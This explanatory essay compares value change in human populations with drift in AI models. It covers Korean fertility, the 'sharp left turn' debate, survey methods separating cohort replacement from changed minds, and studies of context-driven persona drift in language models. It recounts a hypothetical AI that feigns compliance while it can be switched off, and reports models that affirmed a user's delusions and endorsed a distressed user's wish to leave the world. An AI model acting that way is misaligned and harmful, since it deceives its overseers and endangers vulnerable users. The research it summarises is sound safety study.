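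Some parents wanted a son to continue the family line and support them in old age. In 1971 the average ideal family had 3.7 children, 2.2 sons and 1.5 daughters, and in a survey about that time 53 percent of women said they would keep having children until they had a boy. Ultrasound, which can reveal the sex of a fetus, became widely available in the mid-1980s. By then couples wanted only one or two children, and many who still wanted a son turned to selective abortion. The number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from 105 in 1980, about the natural ratio, to more than 116 in 1990. The wish for a son was old, but smaller families and ultrasound led parents to act on it in a way no earlier generation had.

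Economists mostly blame the recent decline on costs. *Korea's unborn future*, a paper by Yang, Hwang and Pareliussen for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), identifies the difficulty of combining a career with motherhood as a main cause, together with high spending on housing and private education. Over 75 percent of middle and high school students take private lessons outside school, according to N-IUSSP's *Fewer and later births in South Korea, especially among more educated women*. Koreans most often cite money as the reason for not marrying (29 percent), followed by insecure jobs (15.5 percent).

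Koreans in 1960 were far poorer and had six children per woman, so cost alone cannot explain the fall in births. Children now cost more relative to the life people expect, and such expectations are close to being values. The OECD's *Korea's Unborn Future* finds one sign of this in married women's decisions to work, which used to depend heavily on what they could earn and what their husbands earned. Since the early 2000s these decisions have depended much less on either, which suggests that women may now want careers for their own sake.

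Shin (2021), in *Fertility Intentions and Fertility Plans, and Their Policy Implications*, compared several influences on childbearing in an online survey of married Korean women aged 25 to 39. Pressure from parents, friends and relatives had the strongest effect. The women's own attitudes to having a child had about half that effect, and their sense of control over money and other circumstances had the least. If the people around a woman matter this much, small families can spread without many women changing what they privately want, because each sees fewer friends having a second child. The survey covered only married women, so it cannot show why others never marry, which accounts for much of the decline in births in Korea.

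Shin also used panel data to follow 959 married women who said they planned to have a child within two years. Only 30 percent had one in that time. Another 26.5 percent had given up the plan, 20.5 percent still intended to have a child, and 22.9 percent were undecided. The share who carried out their plan fell from 32 percent in 2008–2010 to 25 percent in 2016–2018. An intention is much more definite than an ideal, and here too behaviour fell short of it. But the women who gave up had, whatever their reasons, changed at least one goal they were acting on.

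### The argument from contraception

One of the best-known arguments about AI draws on this record, treating evolution as training and inclusive genetic fitness as its goal. For most of human history, people who wanted sex, food and the safety of their children left descendants without thinking about genes. When people later came to understand what selection favours, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used this in 2022 to argue that an AI's abilities might leap ahead while its good behaviour failed to keep up. He called this the "sharp left turn".

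Applied to an AI model, the argument is that training rewards some result, such as answers people approve of, and the model acquires aims that happened to produce that result during training. Once the model is more capable, or is used in conditions unlike those in training, pursuing those aims may no longer produce that result. On this view, low fertility in rich countries is evidence that the mismatch can be large.

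Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI and psychology, disputes both halves of the evolutionary story. He does not accept that selection optimised for fitness in the way a developer optimises a program to classify pictures. In his example, a breeder has 100 moths with two variants of a colour gene, and 60 percent of the copies are the light variant. The breeder breeds mainly from the moths that look light, and the light variant rises to 67.5 percent in the next generation. One can calculate that the light variant had the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for light colour, and the fitness figure only measures how strongly. In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in English cities when soot covered the trees, and light ones did better when the air cleared.

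Sotala also does not think that contraception broke a previously intact link between people's desires and reproduction. Foragers limited their families too, often by infanticide. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work from an early age, wanted more of them. According to Sotala, selection gave people many desires, including sex, company, children of their own and making art, along with a complicated way of weighing them that responds to circumstances and that modern people still use. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of participants neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 percent had or wanted them. He tentatively draws a reassuring lesson for AI, that a developer can reward the same thing throughout training, and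 that a model selected for caring about people might keep caring about them much as humans have kept caring about their children.

The Korean figures fit this account better than the birth rate alone would suggest. During the steepest recent fall in the birth rate, most young adults still wanted to marry, and their ideal was still about two children.

One commenter on Sotala's essay accepted nearly all of his facts but thought they did not refute the argument, which was that the same human drives, in new surroundings, now produce much less of what they were selected for. It did not depend on humans suddenly acquiring new drives. Similarly, an AI that wants something else entirely, such as to make tiny metal shapes, might please people throughout its training because it knows they could switch it off. Once they no longer could, it would stop pleasing them, even though its aim had not changed.

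The commenter added that some drives, such as the one to blink, closely determine behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, barely constrain it. For almost all of history nobody tried to wipe out a disease. Then people learned how diseases spread, and within a short time they had eradicated smallpox. An observer could easily have mistaken this for a new drive, but the motives were old. As a mind works out more for itself how to get what it wants, its past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next.

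In reply, Sotala accepts that a system trained to pursue a goal in one setting may not keep pursuing it in another, but he denies that the human record gives reason to expect behaviour so different that nobody would recognise the original goal. This seems right about motives, since Korean parents who pay for years of private lessons for an only child are still looking after their offspring. The results are less reassuring, because a fertility rate of 0.72 is about a third of replacement. A developer who trained a model to produce some result would care about losing two-thirds of it, even if the model's motives were still recognisable.

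### Human numbers as a measure of success

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, goes further and counts humans as a success for evolution. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure humans exceed a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. If intelligence tended to turn creatures away from reproducing, he argues, the archaeological record should contain species that built cities, lost interest in having young and died out, but no one has found any. Childless individuals do not change the result, because evolution works through many variations, most of which fail. And if people ever became too reluctant to have children, the genes of those who want them would spread.

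Critics in the discussion objected to using total numbers as the measure. A gene can give its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours while each copy slightly lowers the number of children everyone has. Such a gene will spread through the whole species even if the species shrinks as a result. A gene with the opposite effects will vanish, even though it would have made the species larger. Selection within a species therefore favours genes that become more common relative to others, and total numbers are a by-product. Most people knowingly do poorly by the standard of relative frequency. A man who wanted as many copies of his genes as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, and very few men do.

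Cannell answered that a measure is flawed if it counts a gene as successful while the gene drives its species to extinction, and that selection also acts on groups and species. But a large population is weak evidence that a creature wants what it was selected for. One commenter, who used total body mass as a rough measure of success, conceded that cattle score higher than humans because humans breed them for food. The human population also grew largely because fewer people died young, as in Korea, where infant deaths fell by more than 90% in forty years.

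Falling fertility is a more direct problem. At 0.8 children per woman, each generation is about 38 percent the size of the last, so three generations reduce 1,000 births to about 55. The total population responds slowly because the large cohorts born earlier are still alive and having children. Korea's fertility dropped below replacement in 1983, but its population kept growing until about 2020, so anyone judging by total population during those years would have seen no problem.

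Another commenter put the world's fertility rate at 2.3, above replacement, and expected groups with high fertility, some of them religious, to replace groups with low fertility. Selection would then correct the error, as Cannell says. But selection changes modern gene pools very slowly, while Korea's fertility rate fell from six children per woman to two in 23 years. High-fertility groups also lose some of their children to the surrounding culture. Cannell does not accept forecasts of human decline as evidence, and he is right that nobody has yet observed the species dying out, but low birth rates have been observed.

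### What would count as a change of values

On Soares's argument, the fall in births was not a change of values. People never valued genetic fitness, and contraception only made this visible. The AI counterpart is training-time misalignment, a mismatch between a model's goals and its developers' intentions that is already there when training ends. (All of this treats the genome as the counterpart of a model's weights, which is itself in dispute.)

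For Sotala, people's values change only if they lose an old desire or gain one that isn't rooted in their old desires. Giving more weight to a career and less to a third child would not qualify. Cannell applies his test to the whole species, so only a collapse in the human population would count as a failure, and he has little need to say whether any particular person's values have changed.

Value drift, a lasting change in what a person acts to bring about, falls between these positions. The fall in the ideal number of children in Korea from four to two is a good candidate, since it has lasted for decades and lower infant mortality cannot explain most of it. The drop in the fertility rate from 1.3 to 0.72 is a weaker one, because the ideal hardly changed and the rate has already begun to recover. The wish for a son may be the clearest case. In 1985, 48 percent of married Korean women said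 a son was necessary to continue the family line and secure their old age. By the mid-1990s, according to Choe and Park, the sense of obligation to have a son had weakened considerably, and in 2000 there were 110 boys born for every 100 girls, down from more than 116 ten years earlier. Tougher penalties for doctors who revealed a baby's sex probably account for some of that fall, but they do not explain why fewer people felt they needed a son.

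## Whether people changed their minds or were replaced

Cohort replacement and change within cohorts can raise a national average by the same amount. Suppose a population has three equal cohorts. Between 1990 and 2010, the oldest cohort dies, a new one grows up, and the share of people who accept divorce rises from 40 to 60 percent.

The table shows three ways this could have happened, in percentages:

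| | Survey | Born 1930 | Born 1950 | Born 1970 | Born 1990 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 1990 | 20 | 40 | 60 | – | 40 |
| | 2010 | – | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Revision only | 1990 | 40 | 40 | 40 | – | 40 |
| | 2010 | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 1990 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 40 |
| | 2010 | – | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

A population's values could change entirely through replacement, with later cohorts forming different views and keeping them, or entirely through revision, with adults changing their minds. The drift reading of the human record requires that adults changed their minds.

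### Splitting a trend in two

Kranjac and Wagmiller's two slopes can be used to distinguish people changing their minds from people being replaced, for any opinion with a roughly steady trend. The slope b is the yearly change within cohorts, and c is the difference per birth year.

In the example, 20 years pass and the average birth year moves from 1950 to 1970. With replacement only, b is 0 and c is 1 point per birth year, so replacement accounts for all 20 points (1 × 20). With revision only, b is 1 and c is 0. In the mixed case, b and c are both 0.5, so revision and replacement account for 10 points each.

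Replacement is also slow, which allows a rough check without a formula. Suppose newcomers replace 1.5 percent of adults a year, roughly the American rate. Even if everyone who died would have said no and every newcomer said yes, support would rise by only 15 points in a decade. If newcomers were 30 points more favourable than the people they replaced, it would rise by 4 or 5 points. When opinion moves faster than that, adults must be changing their minds. Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 47 points in 28 years, while replacement could have added at most 42 points even in the extreme case.

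### Why age, period and cohort are hard to separate

The number b shows that adults moved but not why. People may change because they grow older (an age effect), because something happens to everyone at once (a period effect), or because their cohort grew up in particular conditions (a cohort effect). Researchers would like to measure each, but anyone's age is simply the current year minus their year of birth. Write A, P and C for the yearly effects of age, period and cohort. Then

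A × age + P × year + C × birth year = (A + P) × year + (C − A) × birth year

So b equals A + P and c equals C − A. Surveys supply two numbers, and there are three unknowns.

Suppose each cohort's religiousness stays constant for decades, and each cohort is half a point less religious than the one born a year earlier. One explanation is that upbringing has become more secular and adults never change (A and P are 0, and C is −0.5). Another is that upbringing makes no difference, but people gain half a point of religiousness with each year of age while society as a whole loses half a point each calendar year (A is 0.5, P is −0.5 and C is 0). Both explanations predict the same survey results in every year, so more surveys of the same kind would not distinguish them.

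Researchers can make progress only by adding an assumption. If ageing never makes people less religious, for example, then A is at least 0, and upbringing can account for a decline of at most half a point per birth year. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* describes one family of methods, whose developers argue that such work can produce substantial results as long as the assumptions are explicit and plausible.

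A researcher doesn't have to separate age from period to learn whether adults' views moved, because b includes both. But b describes a cohort's average, which can stay the same while many members switch sides in opposite directions. The average can also move if people with one view die sooner than the rest. Only a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals changed their minds.

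### Two models of a person's answers

When people are asked the same question in two interviews, many give a different answer the second time. Some have changed their minds, and others misheard the question, were in a bad mood or never had a firm view. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, set out two models that might explain the different answers.

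In the active updating model, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it in response to whatever has happened since:

this answer = last answer + new influence

The adjustment becomes part of the starting point for the next answer, so changes last until something else changes them. In the settled dispositions model, a person has a fixed baseline, formed before the surveys began, and wobbles around it:

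this answer = personal baseline + temporary influence

A news story may raise someone's answer one year, but the effect is gone by the next interview. The baseline need not be a strong conviction, and the model also fits someone who answers almost at random, because their answers don't build on one another.

Two interviews can't distinguish the models, since both allow an answer to change once. Three can. Take a man who says in 2006 that abortion should be illegal after rape and in 2008 that it should be legal. If he has updated his view, the best guess for 2010 is "legal". If he is wobbling around a baseline, his two earlier answers are equally informative, and he is as likely to go back as to stay. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions:

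expected third answer = α + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

The number φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers predict the third equally well, as in the settled model. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of lasting change. The number β measures consistency. It is 0 when the earlier answers predict nothing and near 1 when people's answers hardly fluctuate.

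They applied the formula to 183 items from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014. The items covered politics, free speech, race, gender, sexual morality, religion and habits such as going to bars. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40 percent. For most of the others, φ was only slightly above 0.5.

Answers to the question about abortion after rape show how small the lasting change was. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of those people were answering at random, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 or so people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. Using the same method, they found lasting change in less than 1 percent of people on most questions, and in no more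 than 5 percent on any question.

These figures are probably too low by about half. If 37 people had changed their minds permanently and the other 220 were wavering between answers, the 37 and half of the 220 would have kept their new answers, or 147 people in all. That is 1.6 percent of the sample, so the conclusion that few people change in a short period still holds.

### Where adults did update

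Kiley and Vaisey found several kinds of exception, including all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating. They had predicted this because leading Democrats, including Barack Obama, endorsed same-sex marriage during those years, and some leading Republicans began to support it too. They argue that an issue has to be very prominent before many adults reconsider it, and that only a few issues can be that prominent at once.

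People who changed party also tended to stay with the new one, but people over 30 made hardly any lasting change in how liberal or conservative they called themselves. Kiley and Vaisey infer that adults adjust their party to fit their general outlook more than the other way round.

Religious activity and socialising in bars showed more lasting change than most private opinions. A woman who starts going to church makes friends there who give her a reason to keep going, but a change of opinion that nobody else knows about has no such support.

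Some of the largest values of φ did not involve a change of mind in the ordinary sense. For confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, φ was 0.95 among people interviewed from 2008 to 2012, whose first two interviews were before and after Obama succeeded George W. Bush. It was 0.57 among those interviewed from 2010 to 2014, when the president stayed the same. Someone who trusted one president and distrusted the next could have had the same political values throughout.

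Other exceptions are harder to explain. People did some updating on the ideal number of children, the morality of premarital sex and whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, though none of these issues was especially prominent in those years. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may change people's views about families.

They also tested whether lasting change was concentrated among the young. Of the 108 items with any sign of updating, only 22 differed consistently by age, and 14 of those showed more updating among younger people. On some of these, such as whether most people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, the signs of updating disappeared after age 30. Older people updated more on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people in their twenties may not have had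 to think about.

Some people who are interviewed repeatedly may try to give the same answers as before to look consistent, which would hide real changes. Kiley and Vaisey think this was a minor problem because the answers were too inconsistent for many people to have been doing it.

### The same panels analysed another way

Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) replaces their earlier prediction of the third answer with a comparison of complete models. Predicting only the third answer wastes information, because a person who says yes, yes and then no gives the earlier method almost no information. The new method identifies which model best fits the averages, the spread and the correlations across all three interviews.

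The more than 500 questions reported in the study are 183 items counted separately in each panel that included them, which makes 536 cases. A settled model fitted best in 71 percent of cases and an updating model in 16 percent, and the remaining 13 percent were inconclusive. Sixty-nine items came out as settled in all three panels. Only three came out as updating in all three, and these were all habits or possessions (reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home).

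The test favoured the settled model most often for social trust (91 percent of cases), gender (89 percent) and civil liberties (86 percent). Signs of updating were most common for religious activity (50 percent) and social life (41 percent). Vaisey and Kiley note that their test favours updating whenever there is meaningful evidence that even a small group changed permanently. Neither of their methods can show how large that group is.

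Their tests provide little evidence about a slow shift shared by everyone. If every respondent became slightly more tolerant between interviews, the order of respondents would stay the same, and the 2020 formula would assign the whole shift to α and leave φ at 0.5. One of the two settled models in the 2021 comparison also allows the average to shift. A stricter model that allows no shift in the average fitted 83 percent of the cases acceptably. But a drift of half a point a year adds up to only 2 points over a four-year panel, which is easy to miss, and to 15 points over 30 years.

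Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about literature in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, so the pattern may not be limited to survey answers.

### Subjects that are hard to discuss

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked whether views on some subjects change by replacement more than views on others. They took 56 World Values Survey questions from eight countries, including Argentina, Japan, Mexico, South Africa and Sweden, with answers from 1981 to 2020. They also recruited 802 people from those countries online to rate how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most of the countries. Swedes also rated race and immigration as hard to discuss, and Argentines rated corruption that way.

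For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers birth year alone explains. They divided that by the amount explained when each cohort's average can also rise or fall at a steady rate over time. A ratio near 1 means that letting cohort averages change explains almost no additional variation.

Views on subjects that were hard to discuss had changed about as much as views on other subjects. But the ratio tended to be higher for them, meaning that more of the change followed year of birth. Questions one standard deviation harder to discuss had a ratio about 0.15 higher on average. The views that changed within cohorts were mostly about confidence in institutions and the qualities people want in children. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts shifted around the time of the trials of the former military rulers.

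Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey offer two explanations. Views on such matters may be so central to a person's outlook that they aren't open to revision, or people may talk about them so rarely that they never learn that others think differently. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The volunteers who rated the questions were also not representative of their countries.

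The ratio is not the share of the change that replacement caused. Respondents' birth years span most of a century and the surveys only about 40 years, so birth year explains more of the variation even when b and c are equal. In the researchers' made-up example of a population where cohorts differ and everyone also changes, the ratio is 0.72. The ratio of about 0.67 for American attitudes to homosexuality is therefore consistent with the earlier estimate that more than half of the rise in acceptance came from change within cohorts.

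### Older people who became more tolerant

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) found that people aged 60 and over did not change their attitudes less than people aged 18 to 39. If adults rarely changed, the older group should have changed least. The paper used 25 rounds of the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2004 to separate change within cohorts from the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones. The questions covered women and black Americans, the civil liberties of groups such as atheists, communists and gay people, and private matters such as divorce and the right to die.

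Older cohorts changed significantly, often by more than younger ones, and usually towards tolerance. Conner's *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (2008) reports that the over-60s became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while the under-40s became less so. The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008) reports that older people were nearly three times as likely as younger ones to have stopped blaming black Americans' problems on personal failings such as lack of motivation. However, both age groups became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. Older people started from much more conservative positions, so they had further to move and were still less liberal overall.

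Danigelis and colleagues did not follow the same individuals, and deaths among people over 60 can shift a cohort's average. If half of 1,000 people aged 65 are tolerant, and 40 percent of the tolerant and 60 percent of the intolerant die over the next 20 years, the survivors will be 300 tolerant and 200 intolerant people. Tolerance will have risen from 50 to 60 percent even though nobody changed their mind. Educated people tend both to live longer and to be more tolerant, so some of this probably happened. Differences in death rates would not explain why younger cohorts became less tolerant on free speech, or why older people became more conservative on divorce.

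Much of the apparent conflict with Kiley and Vaisey comes from the different lengths of time studied. If 1 percent of adults make a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, a cohort's average moves by up to 15 points in 30 years. At 2 percent, which the corrected calculation suggests for some survey questions, it moves by up to 30. The actual movement is smaller because some people change in the opposite direction. A four-year panel can therefore find that nearly everyone's views are settled even though cohorts change considerably over a generation, as the Detroit mothers Arland Thornton studied did between 1962 and 1980.

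The periods also differ. The panels ran from 2006 to 2014, after most of the change in American attitudes to women's work. If adults reconsider a subject mainly while it is prominent, a panel from the 1970s might have shown more people changing their minds about gender and fewer about gay rights.

### Few people changing a lot, or many changing a little

Even when a panel shows that a population moved, it may not show how. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, write the average change as a product:

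average change = R × S × D

Here R is the share of people who changed, S is how far they moved, and D is the share who moved up minus the share who moved down. An average shift of a quarter of a standard deviation could mean that everyone moved up by that much, or that a quarter of people moved up by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move. These two cases can look alike in a yes-or-no survey. If ten people in a hundred switch from no to yes, they may have been firm opponents who converted, or everyone may have moved slightly and these ten were already close to yes.

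To find out how often this happens, the researchers simulated a million populations with different values of R, S and D and different amounts of error in the answers, and kept those that closely matched the General Social Survey's panel data. For legalising marijuana, 911 simulations matched. The direction of change was fairly similar across them, with about four in five of those who changed moving towards legalisation. But the simulations ranged from small shifts in most people to large shifts in a few, and the data did not favour either.

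Support for abortion on any grounds was flat, and the matching simulations included some populations in which nobody changed and others in which a few people changed a great deal in opposite directions. So we can't use Kiley and Vaisey's percentages of people who changed to count how many people's underlying views shifted.

It was even harder to tell which individuals had changed. Even knowing exactly how they had built the simulated populations, Keskintürk and colleagues correctly identified only 43 percent of the people who had changed in simulations based on the marijuana question, and 36 percent in those based on abortion. The figure was 61 percent for a survey about spending on immigration control, which had 17 interviews per person instead of three. They recommend longer panels and more reliable questions.

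The marijuana question also shows a weakness in the 2020 analysis. Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on it and concluded that cohort replacement had mainly driven the change. But support rose from roughly 35 percent in 2006 to nearly 60 percent in less than ten years. Replacement could have supplied at most 15 of those 25 points, and only about 5 if newcomers differed from the people they replaced by 30 points. Most of the rise must therefore have come from adults who changed their minds. If most of them moved by similar amounts, the formula would have missed the change by assigning it to α.

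### How much of the change came from adults

When American opinion changed a lot in a short time, as it did on marijuana and same-sex relations, most of the change came from adults changing their minds. On the roles of women, the replacement of older generations by younger ones accounted for about half of the change until the mid-1990s.

The same calculation can be done for religion, using Pew's figures by decade of birth and rough estimates of the number of adults in each cohort. If every cohort had kept the Christian share that Pew first recorded for it, about 70 percent of American adults would have been Christian in 2023–24. The actual share was 62 percent, down from 78 percent in 2007, so replacement accounts for about half of the fall and adults who left Christianity for the other half.

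On most other subjects the averages moved little, and adults mostly kept the views they had. Where opinion on abortion, euthanasia or divorce changed a good deal in the eight countries, most of the change followed year of birth. People who held the newer views had mostly grown up with them, much as a new model learns from new training text.

The ages of the adults who changed also varied by subject. The Christian share fell most among Americans born in the 1980s, who were in their late teens and twenties when Pew first interviewed their cohort, so their views may still have been forming. Older adults also changed their views on same-sex relations.

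## One model with frozen weights in a long conversation

A single model with frozen weights has no younger cohorts to replace it, so any lasting trend in its answers must come from its context. Researchers can therefore ask a model a question, then ask it again after a stretch of conversation or reading, comparing f_w(q) with f_w(h, q) in the earlier notation.

### Answers before and after a debate

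Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran this test on six models. They call a model's answer to a moral or political question its stated belief, and count a shift whenever the later answer differs from the earlier one. They also measured behaviour, mainly by giving the model a task and software tools, where each choice of tool implied a stance. A model might support veganism in its answers and then book a table at a steakhouse.

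Between the two measurements, the model did one of four things. In debate, it and a model from another family took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In persuasion, only the other model argued, for ten rounds, using one assigned technique, such as supplying facts or telling stories that invite empathy. In reading, the model summarised political writings of up to 80,000 words. In research, it searched the web for material about such writings. Debate and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and potentially harmful requests, while reading and research covered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

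The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated beliefs before the slash and behaviour after it. The persuasion figures are for the technique of supplying facts.

| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
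| Grok 4 (xAI) | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after a debate and nearly three-quarters after persuasion. These figures do not show how much ten rounds of argument would change GPT-5's moral views in general, because Geng and colleagues picked dilemmas and requests on which the two models disagreed. Many of these were probably close calls, where a small push is enough to change the answer. Some of the change may also have been towards caution, since Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the risky requests and tended to convince its partner that they might be harmful.

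Reading had less effect than argument, and it mostly moved the models toward the views in the text. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to 21.6 percent of the survey questions. Reading conservative writings raised that share by 7.2 percentage points, and reading progressive ones lowered it by 1.4. Geng and colleagues think the models had more room to move right because they started on the left.

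Words and actions changed by different amounts, as Korean family ideals and births did. GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more than its behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. The other model's persuasion technique made much more difference to GPT-5's stated beliefs, which changed in 61 to 73 percent of cases, than to its behaviour, which changed in 40 to 44 percent. Perhaps any long argument unsettles a model's choices, whatever its content. Some of the choices might also have changed without an argument, because a model picks its output partly at random and can choose differently when asked the same question twice.

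Stated beliefs also moved within the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A developer who checked a model's opinions after a short exchange would have missed much of the change in its behaviour. When models read texts instead, longer conservative texts had a larger effect, up to 80,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Progressive texts mostly had their effect early or not at all.

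Some models may have learned relevant facts from their reading, which would not be drift. Geng and colleagues tested this by removing the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic and repeating the reading test on ten topics. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90 percent of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and still changed 90 percent after they removed the 200 most relevant sentences. In other combinations the shift rose or fell without a clear pattern. They conclude that a text's general framing affects the model more than its particular facts do. However, they acknowledge that selecting sentences by similarity of meaning can miss information that bears on a topic indirectly.

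### The Assistant Axis

Geng and colleagues looked only at the models' outputs, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at the numbers computed inside the models. A model learns to imitate many characters from text by many writers, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful and harmless assistant. Lu and colleagues wanted to know how firmly a model stays in that role.

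For each token, every layer of a network computes a list of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with the input. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions as each character under five different sets of instructions, giving 1,200 answers per character. The researchers discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the part and averaged the activations over the rest, so that each character became a single point. They also averaged the activations over answers the model gave as itself, then subtracted the average of all the characters from this point. They named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

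A separate calculation, which didn't use the assistant's answers, found the direction along which the characters differed most. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. In all three models, evaluators and consultants were towards one end and bards, ghosts or tricksters were towards the other. So the distinction between the assistant and everyone else seems to be a major feature of how these models represent characters.

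Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas, with another model playing the user. When the user asked for help with coding or writing, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional troubles, as if in therapy, or discussed whether AI might be self-aware. The pattern held for all three models, whichever of three other models played the user.

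The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. A model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, which fits poorly with the slow slide that "drift" suggests. A model could also return to the assistant's usual range. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts.

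Being far from the assistant end made models more likely to give harmful answers, though the character they played also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one long simulated conversation, a user's family was worried about the user's beliefs, and Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

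To test whether the position itself was a cause, the researchers stopped the activations from falling below a floor. At certain layers they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along it, and τ is the floor. Suppose τ is 5. If the activations lie at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If they lie at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings them back to 5. With this floor, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to prompts meant to draw them into a harmful role, and they scored about as well as before on four ability tests. In replays of the two troubling conversations, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs and Llama recognised that the user was in distress.

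The 60 percent figure may overstate how well the method works, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by trying many settings on the same tests. None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### Working sessions with coding agents

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 57 long, real sessions between people and AI agents, mostly spent writing software. It compared 23 models on one of these sessions, which ran to 9,643 steps. At 12 points, the researchers copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the model answered, so that the questions could not influence one another. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model would answer that it had no preferences after meaningless filler text of the same length, but might answer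 "Python" after the real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled the usual assistant. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler.

This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model in character, but the two tests measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a conversation that a different model had produced.

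The change was there at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily with session length. It remained after compaction, the step in which an agent replaces an overlong context with a summary. Sessions with shuffled or unrelated content had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be working text of this general kind rather than the history of one particular project.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to the assistant's manner. It stated that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictates the answer that scored well. On tasks that required a strict output format, Ding and colleagues found that a reminder that didn't mention the assistant's character worked equally well, and they regard the reminder as a general reset.

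Newer models are not always steadier. In an extension from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 changed most, by 1.20 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 came in between. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which model does the scoring. When five models scored the larger set of sessions, they disagreed even about whether the average change was up or down, although they mostly agreed on which models changed more. A favourite programming language is also a minor preference. Ding and colleagues measured a change in manner and did not claim that anything more lasting had changed inside the models.

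### Where conversations between models end up

When both speakers are models, no person steers the conversation back. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar content and style got similar numbers.

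Conversations between copies of the same model started in roughly the same place for every model. Over the 20 turns they separated, and each model's conversations ended in a different region, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and so did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the mathematical term for a state a system tends to settle into. A model's weights thus influence where a long conversation goes as well as how it begins.

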